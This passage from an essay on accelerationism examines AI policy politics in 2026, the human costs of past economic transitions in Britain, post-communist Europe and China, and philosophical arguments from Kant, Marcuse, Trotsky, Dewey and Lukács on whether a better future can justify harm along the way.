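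One difficulty for d/acc is that defence and attack often need the same knowledge. A program that finds security flaws can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. D/acc also does little for people who lose their jobs, because protective technologies such as air filters don't replace lost income. But its answer to the argument from delay is better than e/acc's, since it involves asking which kinds of progress save lives and at what risk.

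In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticise e/acc from the perspective of post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for everyone to have enough instead of pursuing ever more output. They object most to e/acc's "blind faith in markets", which they describe as managing 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. They argue that if companies train AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, the AI will pursue that goal too. They favour AI that works as a tool over agents that act on their own. They would also cap resource use, because when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more and use up the resources saved.

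Andreessen anticipates this objection by arguing that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago. But there are now about three times as many Americans, and warming depends on total emissions. The post-growth school is less convincing on medicine. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could bring dramatic improvements in health, and anyone who wants to slow AI down has to weigh those improvements against the resources saved.

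O'Neill and colleagues take the possibility of mass unemployment seriously, and want a wealth tax and a basic income if it happens. They also point out that low-paid workers in poor countries prepare the data used to train AI, while most of the value goes to firms in rich countries. Srnicek and Williams want to speed up automation and O'Neill and colleagues want to restrain it, but both groups propose a basic income to make up for lost wages, an idea Andreessen rejects.

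### Accelerationists in Washington

E/acc's preference for leaving AI to the market has had much more influence on American politics than its theory of the universe. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and a former partner at his firm, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described an "accelerationist AI doctrine" at the White House and a durable alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. The same month, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's leading adviser on AI, thought fears about the technology were "becoming a panic".

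According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), founders and investors at an October technology festival in San Francisco were delighted with the government's hands-off approach. Maréchal (2026) warns in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that belief in a moral duty to build superhuman AI as fast as possible is no longer confined to the fringes of the industry.

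It is harder to say how much e/acc influenced this. Investors disliked regulation long before 2022, and they can oppose it without a theory of entropy. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by a group that monitors business influence on government, points to Sacks's investments in AI and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. E/acc supplied a moral argument, that caution kills, which sounds better in public than a complaint about costs.

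The alliance may not last in its present form. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that the industry was already preparing for a Democratic Congress, and the Democrats won the midterm elections a month later. Trump has also wavered. In November, *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

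Basu's *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (2026) describes the president and the AI companies as partners in an enormous bet, and argues that neither could plausibly deny responsibility if it went wrong. Unconditional accelerationists maintain that nobody steers acceleration, but the people in Washington who chose to go faster have said so publicly.

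## What have fast transitions cost the people in them?

Accelerationists and their critics both argue from history. Marx and Lyotard wrote about English workers during the Industrial Revolution, Land admires what Deng Xiaoping did in China, and opponents of rapid reform point to the deaths that followed the end of communism in Eastern Europe. Britain, China and most of Eastern Europe are now much richer than before these changes. But the people who lived through them suffered to very different degrees, and some got far more help than others.

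### Britain's long pause

Friedrich Engels, Marx's friend and co-author, described the misery of English factory towns in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named a period after Engels and compared what each British worker produced with the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the real wage by only 12%. If pay had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more.

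The gap opened mostly after 1800. Allen's figures for average growth per year are:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five before average pay began to rise. Over that time, profits grew from about 20% of national income to over 40%, while the shares going to workers and landowners shrank. Workers caught up later in the century, when wages grew faster than output.

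Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. If a new machine lets one spinner do the work of two, the country has in effect gained extra workers, but it has no more mills, houses or roads for them. Employers then could rarely make up for missing buildings and equipment by hiring more workers, so the owners of buildings and equipment could charge more, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. Working families saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more building. By about 1850 there was enough capital to go with the machines, and wages began to rise with output, around the time Marx made his gloomy prediction about them.

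Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because owners needed the extra income to invest. If so, the harm was a necessary part of the transition, which is a better argument than most accelerationists have offered. But it assumes that only owners could save. Governments can also tax and build, though from 1793 to 1815 the British government instead borrowed enormous sums to fight France. When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages barely lagged behind output, so machines alone did not cause the pause in wage growth. The population was also growing fast, and the government left the building of towns to anyone who could profit from it. Builders put up those towns "on the cheap", as Allen says. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in Liverpool and about 45 in Surrey.

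The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the pause. He argues that wages rose faster than Allen thinks and output more slowly, so that workers were the main winners. Much of the dispute is about prices, because what a wage could buy depended on the cost of bread, rent and cloth. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better in some parts and worse in others, and that even Clark's figures contain a pause, though a milder one.

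Nicholas Crafts raises a subtler objection, that employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, while workers compare them with the price of what they buy. Suppose a mill pays a spinner ten shillings a week while the price of cloth falls from a shilling a yard to sixpence. The mill must now sell twenty yards of cloth to cover the wage instead of ten, but if bread is no cheaper, the spinner can buy no more of it. Crafts finds that labour's share of national income changed little, which suggests that much of the gain went to people who bought cheap goods rather than to mill owners. He still agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than workers' living standards, so their disagreement is more about who was to blame than about how workers lived.

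### The handloom weavers

Averages don't show how the worst-off fared. In the 1780s, new spinning machines filled Britain with cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) reports that this demand raised weavers' earnings so much that the 1790s became known as their "golden age". Their high pay also made it profitable to invent even a rather inefficient loom that could replace them.

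In Bolton, a cotton town near Manchester, a handloom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 33 shillings in 1795 to 14 in 1815 and about 5½ around 1830, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm in *The Age of Revolution* (1962). Food was cheaper in 1830 than in 1815, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost wages. Power looms cannot explain the first part of the fall, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so the good wages of the 1790s had drawn too many people into the trade. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and weavers who might have recovered from the overcrowding also had to compete with machines.

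These looms also changed the mind of David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time. He had believed that machinery would benefit everyone, including workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how he served on a parliamentary committee on poor relief and saw what power looms were doing to the cotton trade. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his main book to withdraw his earlier opinion.

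Many weavers could not follow their trade into the factory, because mill owners preferred to hire women and children. About 240,000 people wove cotton by hand in 1820, and about 40,000 still did in 1850. The weavers got almost no compensation. In 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law intended to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse if they wanted relief, and in 1835 it refused to support the weavers' wages. Mill owners and everyone who bought cotton cloth gained, and so eventually did the weavers' grandchildren. The average British worker's wages stalled for a time, but many weavers were worse off for the rest of their lives.

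### Russia, Hungary and seven million deaths

Between 1989 and 1991 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and their successors began to replace central planning with markets. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) estimates that there were about 7.3 million excess deaths from 1991 to 1999, meaning deaths beyond those that would have occurred if earlier death rates had continued. In Russia, men's life expectancy fell by seven years between 1988 and 1995. It fell by a year and a half in Hungary, and began to rise early in the 1990s in Poland and the Czech Republic.

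Middle-aged men with little schooling were the most likely to die. Most of the extra deaths came from heart disease and drinking, including accidents and poisoning. Starvation was not the cause, since Russia's richer industrial regions lost more people than its poorer ones. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* reports that men's life expectancy in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus returned to its 1989 level only in 2013.

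Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed mass privatisation for a rise in deaths among working-age men. They counted a programme as mass privatisation if it transferred at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years, through giveaways to insiders or vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares. Comparing post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, and allowing for changes in income, price reforms and other differences, they found that mass privatisation went with a 12.8% rise in the death rate of men aged 15 to 59. It also went with a large rise in male unemployment, which they thought might explain the deaths. Where more than 45% of people belonged to at least one social organisation, such as a union or a church, the rise in deaths was only 3.4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

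Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, repeated the analysis after recoding the start of privatisation, because the data did not match the published definition. They also allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect health, since a sale in autumn cannot explain deaths from the previous spring, and accounted for whether a country's death rate had long been rising. Any one of these changes substantially weakened the link between privatisation and deaths, and any two removed it. One combination suggested that privatisation had saved lives. In a longer working paper, they found no effect across Russian regions. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski also disputed the original finding, using the same data.

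Stuckler, King and McKee then joined a larger team that studied towns instead of countries. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them the state had given up at least 90% of the employer's shares within two years, and in the other ten less than half. The team matched the towns on factors including wages, pollution and earlier death rates, and interviewed nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Among men of working age, about 10.6% in the fast towns had died by the end of 1998, against 9.3% in the slow ones. After adjustment for age, occupation, drinking and other differences, mortality was 13% higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%.

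This answers part of Earle and Gehlbach's criticism, because death rates in the two groups of towns had not differed before privatisation. Death rates among relatives who lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s did not differ either. But the unadjusted gap is only about 70 deaths among 5,000 men, and the result for women was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017), in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, also doubt that the towns were alike. The government at first banned the sale of some enterprises, and their towns may have kept better supplies of goods for longer, which could explain why fewer men died there. They add that many demographers think the peak in deaths was partly a delayed effect of policy in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev's government restricted alcohol from 1985, and some heavy drinkers who survived because of this died when the restrictions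 lapsed. Fast privatisation probably did some harm, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the seven million deaths.

Comparing Hungary and Russia is more useful for reducing such harm. Scheiring and colleagues studied 52 Hungarian towns and 514 Russian ones, and found that more men died in Hungarian towns that lost more industrial jobs. Deaths in Russian towns followed the same pattern, although the Russian records did not separate men from women. In Russia, a typical difference between towns in industrial job losses was associated with about 25 extra deaths per 100,000 people, almost the same as a typical difference in drinking. Yet Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia and had a much milder mortality crisis.

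Scheiring and colleagues think Hungary's policies made the difference. A Hungarian who lost a job around 1990 could receive benefits for up to two years, at 70% of previous pay for the first six months. Many older workers took early retirement. In Russia, the average unemployment benefit in 1993 was 12% of average pay, and in 1992 only 12% of unemployed people had received any help. Many Russians kept a job on paper while their employers paid them late or not at all. The explanation is plausible, but Scheiring and colleagues did not directly test the effect of benefits, and binge drinking was a much worse problem in Russia.

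Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, destroying most people's savings. Every citizen received a privatisation voucher, but many sold theirs for a little cash, and managers often ended up controlling the firms. By the late 1990s a few businessmen owned much of the country's oil and metal industry. The people who gained most were therefore rarely those who had lost their jobs or whose fathers had died.

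### Which countries were the fast ones?

Economists usually call rapid privatisation and the rapid freeing of prices and trade "shock therapy". In a 2016 paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, Oleh Havrylyshyn, Marian Tupy and Xiaofan Meng argue that it hurt people less than slow reform. Central European and Baltic countries that reformed early had shorter recessions and ended up with better institutions and higher scores on the United Nations Human Development Index. Where reform was slow, well-connected people had more time to enrich themselves from the old system. Havrylyshyn and his co-authors also think official statistics exaggerate the fall in output, because planners had overstated production before 1989 and statisticians missed the unofficial economy afterwards.

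The Russian economist Vladimir Popov, in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, attributes the collapse in output mostly to the sudden change in relative prices. Factories that had relied on cheap fuel, for instance, could not cover their costs at market prices. Popov also points out that several countries that had put off reform, including Belarus and Uzbekistan, were producing more in 2004–05 than in 1989, as were China and Vietnam.

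Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, reviewed 135 studies of this question and found no sign of agreement. Only 28 of the 193 authors worked in the countries concerned, so most of those judging how much pain a reform was worth did so from abroad.

A country can reform quickly in one area and slowly in another. Poland freed most prices almost overnight in January 1990 but took years to sell many of its large state firms. Russia gave away firms very quickly while its other reforms stalled, so Havrylyshyn and his co-authors class it as an "aborted big-bang". Critics of shock therapy can therefore say Russia went too fast, and supporters can say it went too slowly. If Stuckler and colleagues are right, the danger lay mainly in how Russia privatised its firms, and a country can avoid that and still free prices quickly.

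### China: reform without losers, then with them

China was extremely poor in 1978, partly because of an earlier attempt to industrialise quickly. The Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, Mao Zedong's campaign to turn a farming country into an industrial power within a few years, led to a famine that killed roughly 30 million people. Gains since 1978 look larger because planners had made the country poorer before then.

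Deng's reforms were mostly gradual. Local officials let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a fixed quota. Industry followed a similar rule. A steel mill still delivered a set tonnage to the state at the old low price, but could sell the rest at the market price. The mill had a reason to produce more, and factories that depended on cheap steel from the state still received it. The economists Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called this "reform without losers" in a 2000 paper. But officials could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, and anger at corruption helped bring people into Tiananmen Square in 1989.

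The World Bank estimates that the share of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries, fell from 88% in 1981 to less than 1% by the late 2010s. The number of people below that line fell by nearly 800 million. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen of the World Bank found in 2007 that villages accounted for most of the gains to the poor and that much of the progress came in the early 1980s; little of it required anyone to lose a job.

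In *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (2023), Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel dispute this picture. They estimated that the share of people who could not afford basic food, clothing and shelter averaged only about 6% in the 1980s, then rose to 68% in the mid-1990s as subsidised prices disappeared. They are right that cheap rations mattered to poor people. But rationing also limited how much anyone could buy at those prices, and household surveys recorded rising incomes during the 1990s, so the jump to 68% is hard to believe.

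The rural reforms did cause one clear harm, the loss of village health care. In the late 1970s about 90% of villages had a cooperative health scheme, paid for largely by the collective farms. Most of the schemes collapsed when the collective farms broke up, and the government did not start to replace them nationally until 2003. Life expectancy in China, which had risen very quickly under Mao except during the famine, grew by less than a year between the 1982 and 1990 censuses.

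State workers in the cities had kept their jobs through all this, along with housing, clinics and pensions from their employers. In the late 1990s the government decided it could no longer support so many unprofitable firms. Between 1998 and 2003 state enterprises laid off about 28 million people, many of them in the old industrial cities of the north-east. John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai surveyed five large cities and reported in 2006 that unemployment had reached double figures in all of them, and that women and older workers suffered most.

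The government set up centres that were supposed to pay laid-off workers a living allowance for up to three years and help them find work. Giles, Park and Cai found that public assistance reached few people and that most help came from relatives. Much of the Chinese success that Land admires came, for the first fifteen years, from protecting people against the market he wants to set free.

### What nobody can compare

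No society has gone through the same transition both quickly and slowly. The British historian T. S. Ashton argued in 1948 that England's growing population might have fared much worse without the factories, as people did in countries whose populations grew without industrialisation. He could be right, but his comparison doesn't show how people would have fared under industrialisation with better poor relief, which could have given the weavers an income while the factories spread.

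China is also a doubtful model for Russia. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Polish and Russian governments, and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China could add new factories to a country of farmers, while Russia already had far too much heavy industry. About 70% of Chinese workers were in agriculture when reform began, compared with about one in seven in Russia. Young Chinese farmers could move to new workshops without the state having to close anything. Russian steelworkers often had to lose their jobs before finding new ones, at a time when much of the town was also looking for work.

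The figures also omit some of the people affected. Azarova and colleagues could ask only about men who had left a relative in town. Average British wages exclude people who had no work, and deaths are easier to count than the years a Chinese machinist spent playing cards at home after losing her job. The harm was therefore probably greater than the estimates, though people may also have gained things the studies leave out, such as the freedom to leave the village or read a banned book.

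### Speed, help and time

The speed of a transition explains little of the harm by itself. During Engels' pause, output per worker in Britain grew by less than 1% a year, which is slow by modern standards, and the weavers were still ruined. Poland freed its prices almost at once, and men's life expectancy there soon rose. The worst harm came where people lost a livelihood well before they could reach another, which can happen in a slow transition as well as a fast one. The gap between livelihoods may be longer for older workers, even if the economy quickly creates jobs for younger ones. This is why total employment is a poor guide to the harm that AI does to workers whose skills it replaces.

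Safety nets seem to have mattered more than accelerationists usually acknowledge, though the evidence comes from comparing a few countries. Hungary's use of early retirement took so many people out of work that by the late 1990s only about half of Hungarians of working age had jobs. A country that can afford it may do better to pay people for two years while they retrain than to pay them to leave work permanently. Still, Hungary's extra pensions were a smaller loss than the deaths in Russia.

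The costs also lasted longer than people expected. British workers waited about half a century for their wages to keep pace with output, and Russian men's life expectancy took nearly a quarter of a century to return to its earlier level. In 1840, there were sixty years of evidence that machines did very little to make ordinary workers better off, and no one could have known that the next sixty years would be different.

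A country's averages can also recover even if the people who lost most do not. By 1850 handloom weavers no longer lowered the average British wage much, because most had died or left the trade. Russian life expectancy for 2013 reflected only that year's deaths, so a man who died at forty-five in 1994 no longer affected it.

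## How could a better future justify harm on the way?

The case for accepting harm during a transition starts from the harm people suffer if nothing changes. Many people died in the changes in Britain, Russia and China, but people also died young under the old systems. Counting only the victims of change leaves out the people harmed by keeping things as they are.

### Waiting has victims too

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared deaths in India and China. After independence, India had no famine on the scale of the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. But if India had matched China's ordinary death rate in the 1980s, about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. Over eight years that comes to 31 million deaths, about as many as the famine killed. These deaths seldom made the news because they were scattered across households.

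If a government could end such deaths and decides to wait, the people who die in the meantime are victims of that decision. Supporters of e/acc use the same reasoning when they claim that delaying AI kills people. It is a good argument against anyone who thinks caution does no harm.

But deaths under the old order justify the harm of a transition only if preventing them requires that harm. China had lowered its death rate with village clinics, vaccination and food rations, and the famine contributed nothing to that decline. The Indian state of Kerala reached similarly low death rates under elected governments. Drèze and Sen argued for clinics and schools, and they credited India's free press and elections with preventing famine.

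### Putting the transition dip into numbers

Even a change that ends well often makes people poorer first. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright explains why in *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), a draft chapter for a book on alternatives to capitalism. He imagines a socialist party that wins a large majority and meets no armed resistance. Investors would still move their money abroad as soon as they saw the change coming. Supply chains, credit and prices would stop working as they had, and living standards would fall until new institutions took over. Wright calls this transition dip the "transition trough".

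He takes the idea from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who examined workers' interests in such a change in *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism* (1980). Two years later, in *The ethical materialism of John Roemer* (1982), Przeworski wrote that any theory of revolution has to explain when people living under one order would rationally choose another. A simple formula gives one answer:

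Expected gain = p·b·H − c·T − (1 − p)·f·H

In this model, a living standard of 100 points is what people would have had under the old order. During the transition, they live c points below that level for T years. With probability p the new order succeeds, and they then live b points above that level for H years. If it fails, they live f points below it for H years.

Suppose the dip leaves people 20 points worse off for 10 years, a total loss of 200. Success then leaves them 10 points better off than before for 50 years, a total gain of 500. If failure only returns people to the old level, f is zero and the change breaks even when p is 0.4, since 0.4 × 500 is 200. If failure leaves them 5 points worse off for those 50 years, they lose 250, and p has to be 0.6 to break even. The expected gain of 300 then equals the 200 lost in the dip plus the expected loss of 100 from failure.

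The old order may also improve or decline on its own, which changes every term except the lengths of time. In the table, people live at a level of 80 during the dip, 110 afterwards if the change succeeds, and 95 if it fails.

| Average level if the old order continues | Loss in the dip | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 20% |
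| 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
| 105 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 100% |

Two people can therefore agree about a plan's effects and still disagree about whether to try it, because one expects capitalism to decline slightly and the other expects it to improve slightly. Srnicek and Williams began their manifesto with climate breakdown and mass unemployment, which puts them in the first row or worse. Wright assumes that living standards in rich countries will stay flat or rise slowly, which puts him in the other two rows. Anyone who wants drastic change has a reason to exaggerate how bad the future will be without it, so forecasts of collapse need as much checking as promises of plenty.

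### Who lives to see the gain?

If success is certain, someone who lives through all sixty years of the example gains 300 points from the change. Someone with 15 years to live loses 20 points a year for ten years and gains 10 points a year for five, a net loss of 150. Making up for the ten bad years takes twenty good ones, so anyone with fewer than 30 years left loses. In a rich country, that includes most people over their early fifties. If the chance of success is 80% and failure lowers the score by 5 points a year, a person needs nearly 39 more years to break even.

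An older person may still choose the change. A grandmother who expects to lose 150 may have a grandchild who will gain 300, and many people would accept that exchange within their own family. The argument is most appealing in this form because the person who loses has agreed to the loss. It is much harder to defend when a government decides for her or when the gain goes to strangers' grandchildren.

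Wright also expects a government that took equality seriously to make the dip deeper and longer for the middle class than for workers, even if middle-class people stayed better off throughout. Such a government would need votes from both classes, so he doubts that its majority would last.

People living through a dip also cannot tell whether it will end, because in the fifth year of the example they live at 80 whether the change will succeed or fail. Opponents will predict that things will keep getting worse, and recent experience will seem to prove them right. In most democracies, a government that asks for ten years of patience has to face at least two elections, and Wright concludes that it would either lose one or stop holding them. If it stopped holding them, he thinks one-party rule would destroy the democratic society that the change was supposed to create, so a government could get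 through the dip and gain little.

The calculation leaves out things that matter to people. In October 2007 Wright's Berkeley Seminar on Envisioning Real Utopias discussed what shape the dip would have for values other than material interests. Some of those values might not dip at all. Many Poles and Czechs got poorer after 1989, but they could immediately travel, publish and criticise the government. This makes the case for political revolutions stronger than the case for rapid automation, because a dismissed machinist gains no comparable freedom by losing their job.

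### A short deep dip or a long shallow one?

Accelerationists also want change to happen faster, which is a separate question from whether it should happen. Suppose a government can choose between a slow path that lowers well-being by 20 points a year for ten years and a fast one that lowers it by 40 points a year for five. Both paths lose 200 points, but the fast one reaches the new order five years earlier, so over sixty years people have 55 good years instead of 50. If success is certain and each good year adds 10 points, the fast path has a net gain of 350 points, compared with 300 for the slow one.

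This comparison assumes that losing 40 points is twice as bad as losing 20. It is probably more than twice as bad. A family that loses a fifth of its income can give up its holiday and put off repairs. If it loses two-fifths, it may miss the rent or stop heating the house, and then eviction or illness may do lasting damage.

One way to allow for this is to square the yearly loss, then divide by 20 so that the result can be set against the gains. A loss of 20 still counts as 20, but a loss of 40 counts as 80. The harm is then 20 × 10 = 200 on the slow path and 80 × 5 = 400 on the fast one. Once we add the good years that follow, the slow path comes out ahead, 300 to 150. Raising the loss to any power above about 1.3, rescaled in the same way, also puts the slow path ahead.

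A defender of speed can reply that doubling the length of a hardship may also more than double the harm. Savings run out and skills fade, and the villagers of Marienthal gradually stopped taking part in public life. If we square the years instead of the loss, the slow path does 2,000 units of harm and the fast one 1,000. The choice depends on whether people are less able to bear severe hardship or long hardship.

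It also depends on what help they get. On the fast path, a government could borrow 100 points per person to replace half of everyone's loss. Repaying that over fifty years would take 2 points a year, ignoring interest. People would then lose 20 points a year for five years and gain 8 points a year while they repaid the debt, which is better than the slow path on every count. The strongest argument for fast change includes this help, though lenders may not trust a government in the middle of an upheaval.

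In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which applied his ideas to Eastern Europe, Przeworski argued that radical programmes are likely to carry reforms further than gradual ones, even if voters would have preferred to go slowly. By the time people turn against the changes, some are hard to undo. This explains why reformers favour speed, but it gives voters who wanted slower reform little reason to be grateful.

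Rapid change may also bring smaller benefits. Kant wrote in *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784) that a revolution can end despotism and oppression but "will never produce a true reform in ways of thinking", because new prejudices replace the old ones. He thought the public could become enlightened only slowly, through free discussion. A government can also hand out property much faster than people can learn what it is worth. Most of the Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers, for example, had never owned a share.

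### Kant and the house for later generations

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that human reason needs many generations to develop because each person dies too soon. He describes the earlier generations as toiling on a building that only the last will have the good fortune to live in. He finds it strange and puzzling that some generations should suffer for others, but sees no other way for mortal creatures to develop their abilities fully.

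Kant thought that conflict drives human progress. He thanked nature for people's vanity and their desire to possess and rule, without which they would have stayed as gentle and idle as the sheep they herded. He also wrote that "our own intelligent action may hasten" a better age.

The idea that a better future can justify harm has some merit. Everyone alive today uses buildings, crops, medicines and laws that earlier generations produced. Refusing to use them would not help the people who suffered to produce them.

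But Kant also says that the builders laboured "unintentionally". Most of them were working for themselves and their children. Nobody had decided to sacrifice them for future strangers, whereas a planner who ruins one generation to benefit the next does decide this. Nor did Kant think all the suffering was necessary. He expected war and exhaustion to drive states into a league of nations, but he added that they could have used reason to see the need for one at the beginning, "with far less sad experience". On this view, people who want to hasten the better age should try to learn the lesson earlier, which gives them no reason to add to the suffering.

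In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Kant says that the French Revolution may have been so full of misery and atrocities that no right-thinking person would make the experiment again, even with hope of success. Yet he was encouraged by the people in other countries who sympathised with the revolutionaries at some risk to themselves, because he saw their sympathy as evidence of a moral disposition in mankind. On this view, a person can be glad of the good that came out of a disaster without being willing to cause another.

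### Marcuse counts the dead on both sides

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher whom many student rebels of the 1960s admired, thought revolution could sometimes be justified. In *Ethics and Revolution*, Marcuse (1966) proposed a "historical calculus" for deciding when. It would count the people whom the existing society sacrifices in war and peace, including those whose lives are lost or wasted because it uses its wealth badly. It would also estimate the sacrifices a revolution would demand and its chances of reducing the number of victims.

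Suppose preventable disease kills 10,000 people a year in a country that could afford to prevent it, or 200,000 people over twenty years. A revolution that killed 50,000 people and then ended those deaths would save a net 150,000 lives. If it had only a one in five chance of ending them, it would save 40,000 people on average and kill 50,000. Marcuse admitted that such calculations sound inhuman, but he thought they reflected the inhumanity of history, because societies have always sacrificed lives this way without counting them.

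Marcuse believed the English and French revolutions were justified because, for all their terror, they enlarged human freedom. Kant would not have accepted such terror again to bring about the same French Revolution. Marcuse was judging it more than 170 years later, when he knew how it had turned out. People deciding whether to start a revolution can only estimate the outcome, and the ones making the estimate are likely to be those most eager to begin. In a Spanish-language article, Polo Santillán finds Marcuse's reasoning arbitrary in places and concludes that it does not justify political violence.

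Marcuse ruled out arbitrary violence, cruelty and indiscriminate terror whatever the expected gain, because they contradict the purpose of a revolution. In *Murder is not a political weapon* (1977), he opposed the left-wing terrorists who were killing officials and businessmen in West Germany. The victims only represented the system, he wrote, and could be replaced almost without limit. He argued that the killings strengthened the state's power to repress people without making anyone more aware of the repression. They therefore also failed his calculation, since they had victims and no expected gain.

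### Trotsky's argument and Dewey's reply

Leon Trotsky made a forceful version of the baseline argument in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), written in exile in Mexico. Critics said his ideas had led to Stalin's crimes, because both men believed that the end justifies the means. Trotsky pointed to Spain, where many of these critics supported the Republic against General Franco. Modern civil war, he wrote, inevitably kills old people and children. He argued that the Republic's supporters accepted these deaths because they thought civil war better than fascist slavery, so they too believed that an end could justify terrible means.

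This argument is hard to answer for anyone who is not a pacifist. Wright makes the point more mildly, writing in a footnote that "unless the means are completely innocuous, only the ends can justify them". Trotsky adds that a slave who uses violence to break a chain is not the moral equal of the owner who used violence to fasten it.

Trotsky denied that this made everything permissible. He thought the end also needs justifying, and that it is justified if it increases human power over nature and ends people's power over one another. He allowed only means that "really" lead to liberation, which excludes setting workers against each other, deceiving the masses, and trying "to make the masses happy without their participation". He compared this to farming, where one must sow wheat to harvest wheat. By the same reasoning, the formula is wrong to treat the size of the gain and the harm done to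 reach it as separate numbers, because a government that gets through the dip by terror may have reduced the gain or lost it.

Trotsky did not apply this rule consistently to himself. In 1919, during the Russian Civil War, he had issued a decree allowing the Bolsheviks to take officers' relatives hostage. He wrote that it led to scarcely one execution, accepted full responsibility, and called it necessary. But locking up an officer's wife seems unlikely to unite the workers or increase their confidence in themselves, as his rule required.

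The American philosopher John Dewey had led a 1937 inquiry that cleared Trotsky of the charges made against him at Stalin's show trials in Moscow. Replying to Trotsky's pamphlet in *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed that only consequences can justify means. But he objected that Trotsky had not examined the consequences of class struggle, and had instead deduced that it was the right means from what Trotsky called the law of all laws. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to check whether patients recover.

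Dewey distinguished the end people have in mind from the results they get. A sincere belief that a policy will free mankind is no evidence that it will. Anyone who thinks a law of history guarantees success will find almost any temporary loss worthwhile if the better future lasts long enough. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he wanted people to compare its actual results with those of other methods. He suggested that the Soviet Union might have turned out as it did partly because its rulers had not made this comparison.

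Trotsky wanted to write a rejoinder, according to the American Trotskyist Novack (1965), but other work got in the way, and one of Stalin's agents murdered him in 1940. That year Victor Serge, a former Bolshevik whom Stalin had imprisoned, also criticised the pamphlet. His *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* admitted that the germs of Stalinism were present even in the Bolshevism of the heroic early years, which means that some of the seed for Trotsky's wheat was bad.

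Trotsky ended his pamphlet by comparing revolutionaries to swimmers. Many would drown before they reached the other shore, but he thought that joining the movement "with open eyes" gave the highest moral satisfaction. In a postscript he dedicated the pamphlet to his son, a fellow revolutionary who had been dying while he wrote. The comparison fits people who chose the struggle, as his son did, but not the relatives in the 1919 decree, who had not chosen it.

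### Lukács and the guilt of acting

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács thought that people who accept harm should feel its full weight. He was wary of the Bolsheviks until the end of 1918. Foster's *Lukács and the Tragedy of Revolution* describes Lukács's intense inner conflict after the Russian Revolution made revolutionary action seem possible. The conflict shows in two essays he wrote within a few months of each other, and by the second he had come to support the Bolsheviks.

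In *Tactics and Ethics* (1919), Lukács argues that nobody can be neutral. Anyone who chooses communism is responsible for every person who dies for it, "as if he himself had killed them all". Anyone who defends capitalism is equally responsible for its future wars and for the peoples and classes it will oppress. Nobody can be excused on the grounds that one person makes no difference. This makes the baseline argument personal, because someone who refuses to choose is also responsible for the result.

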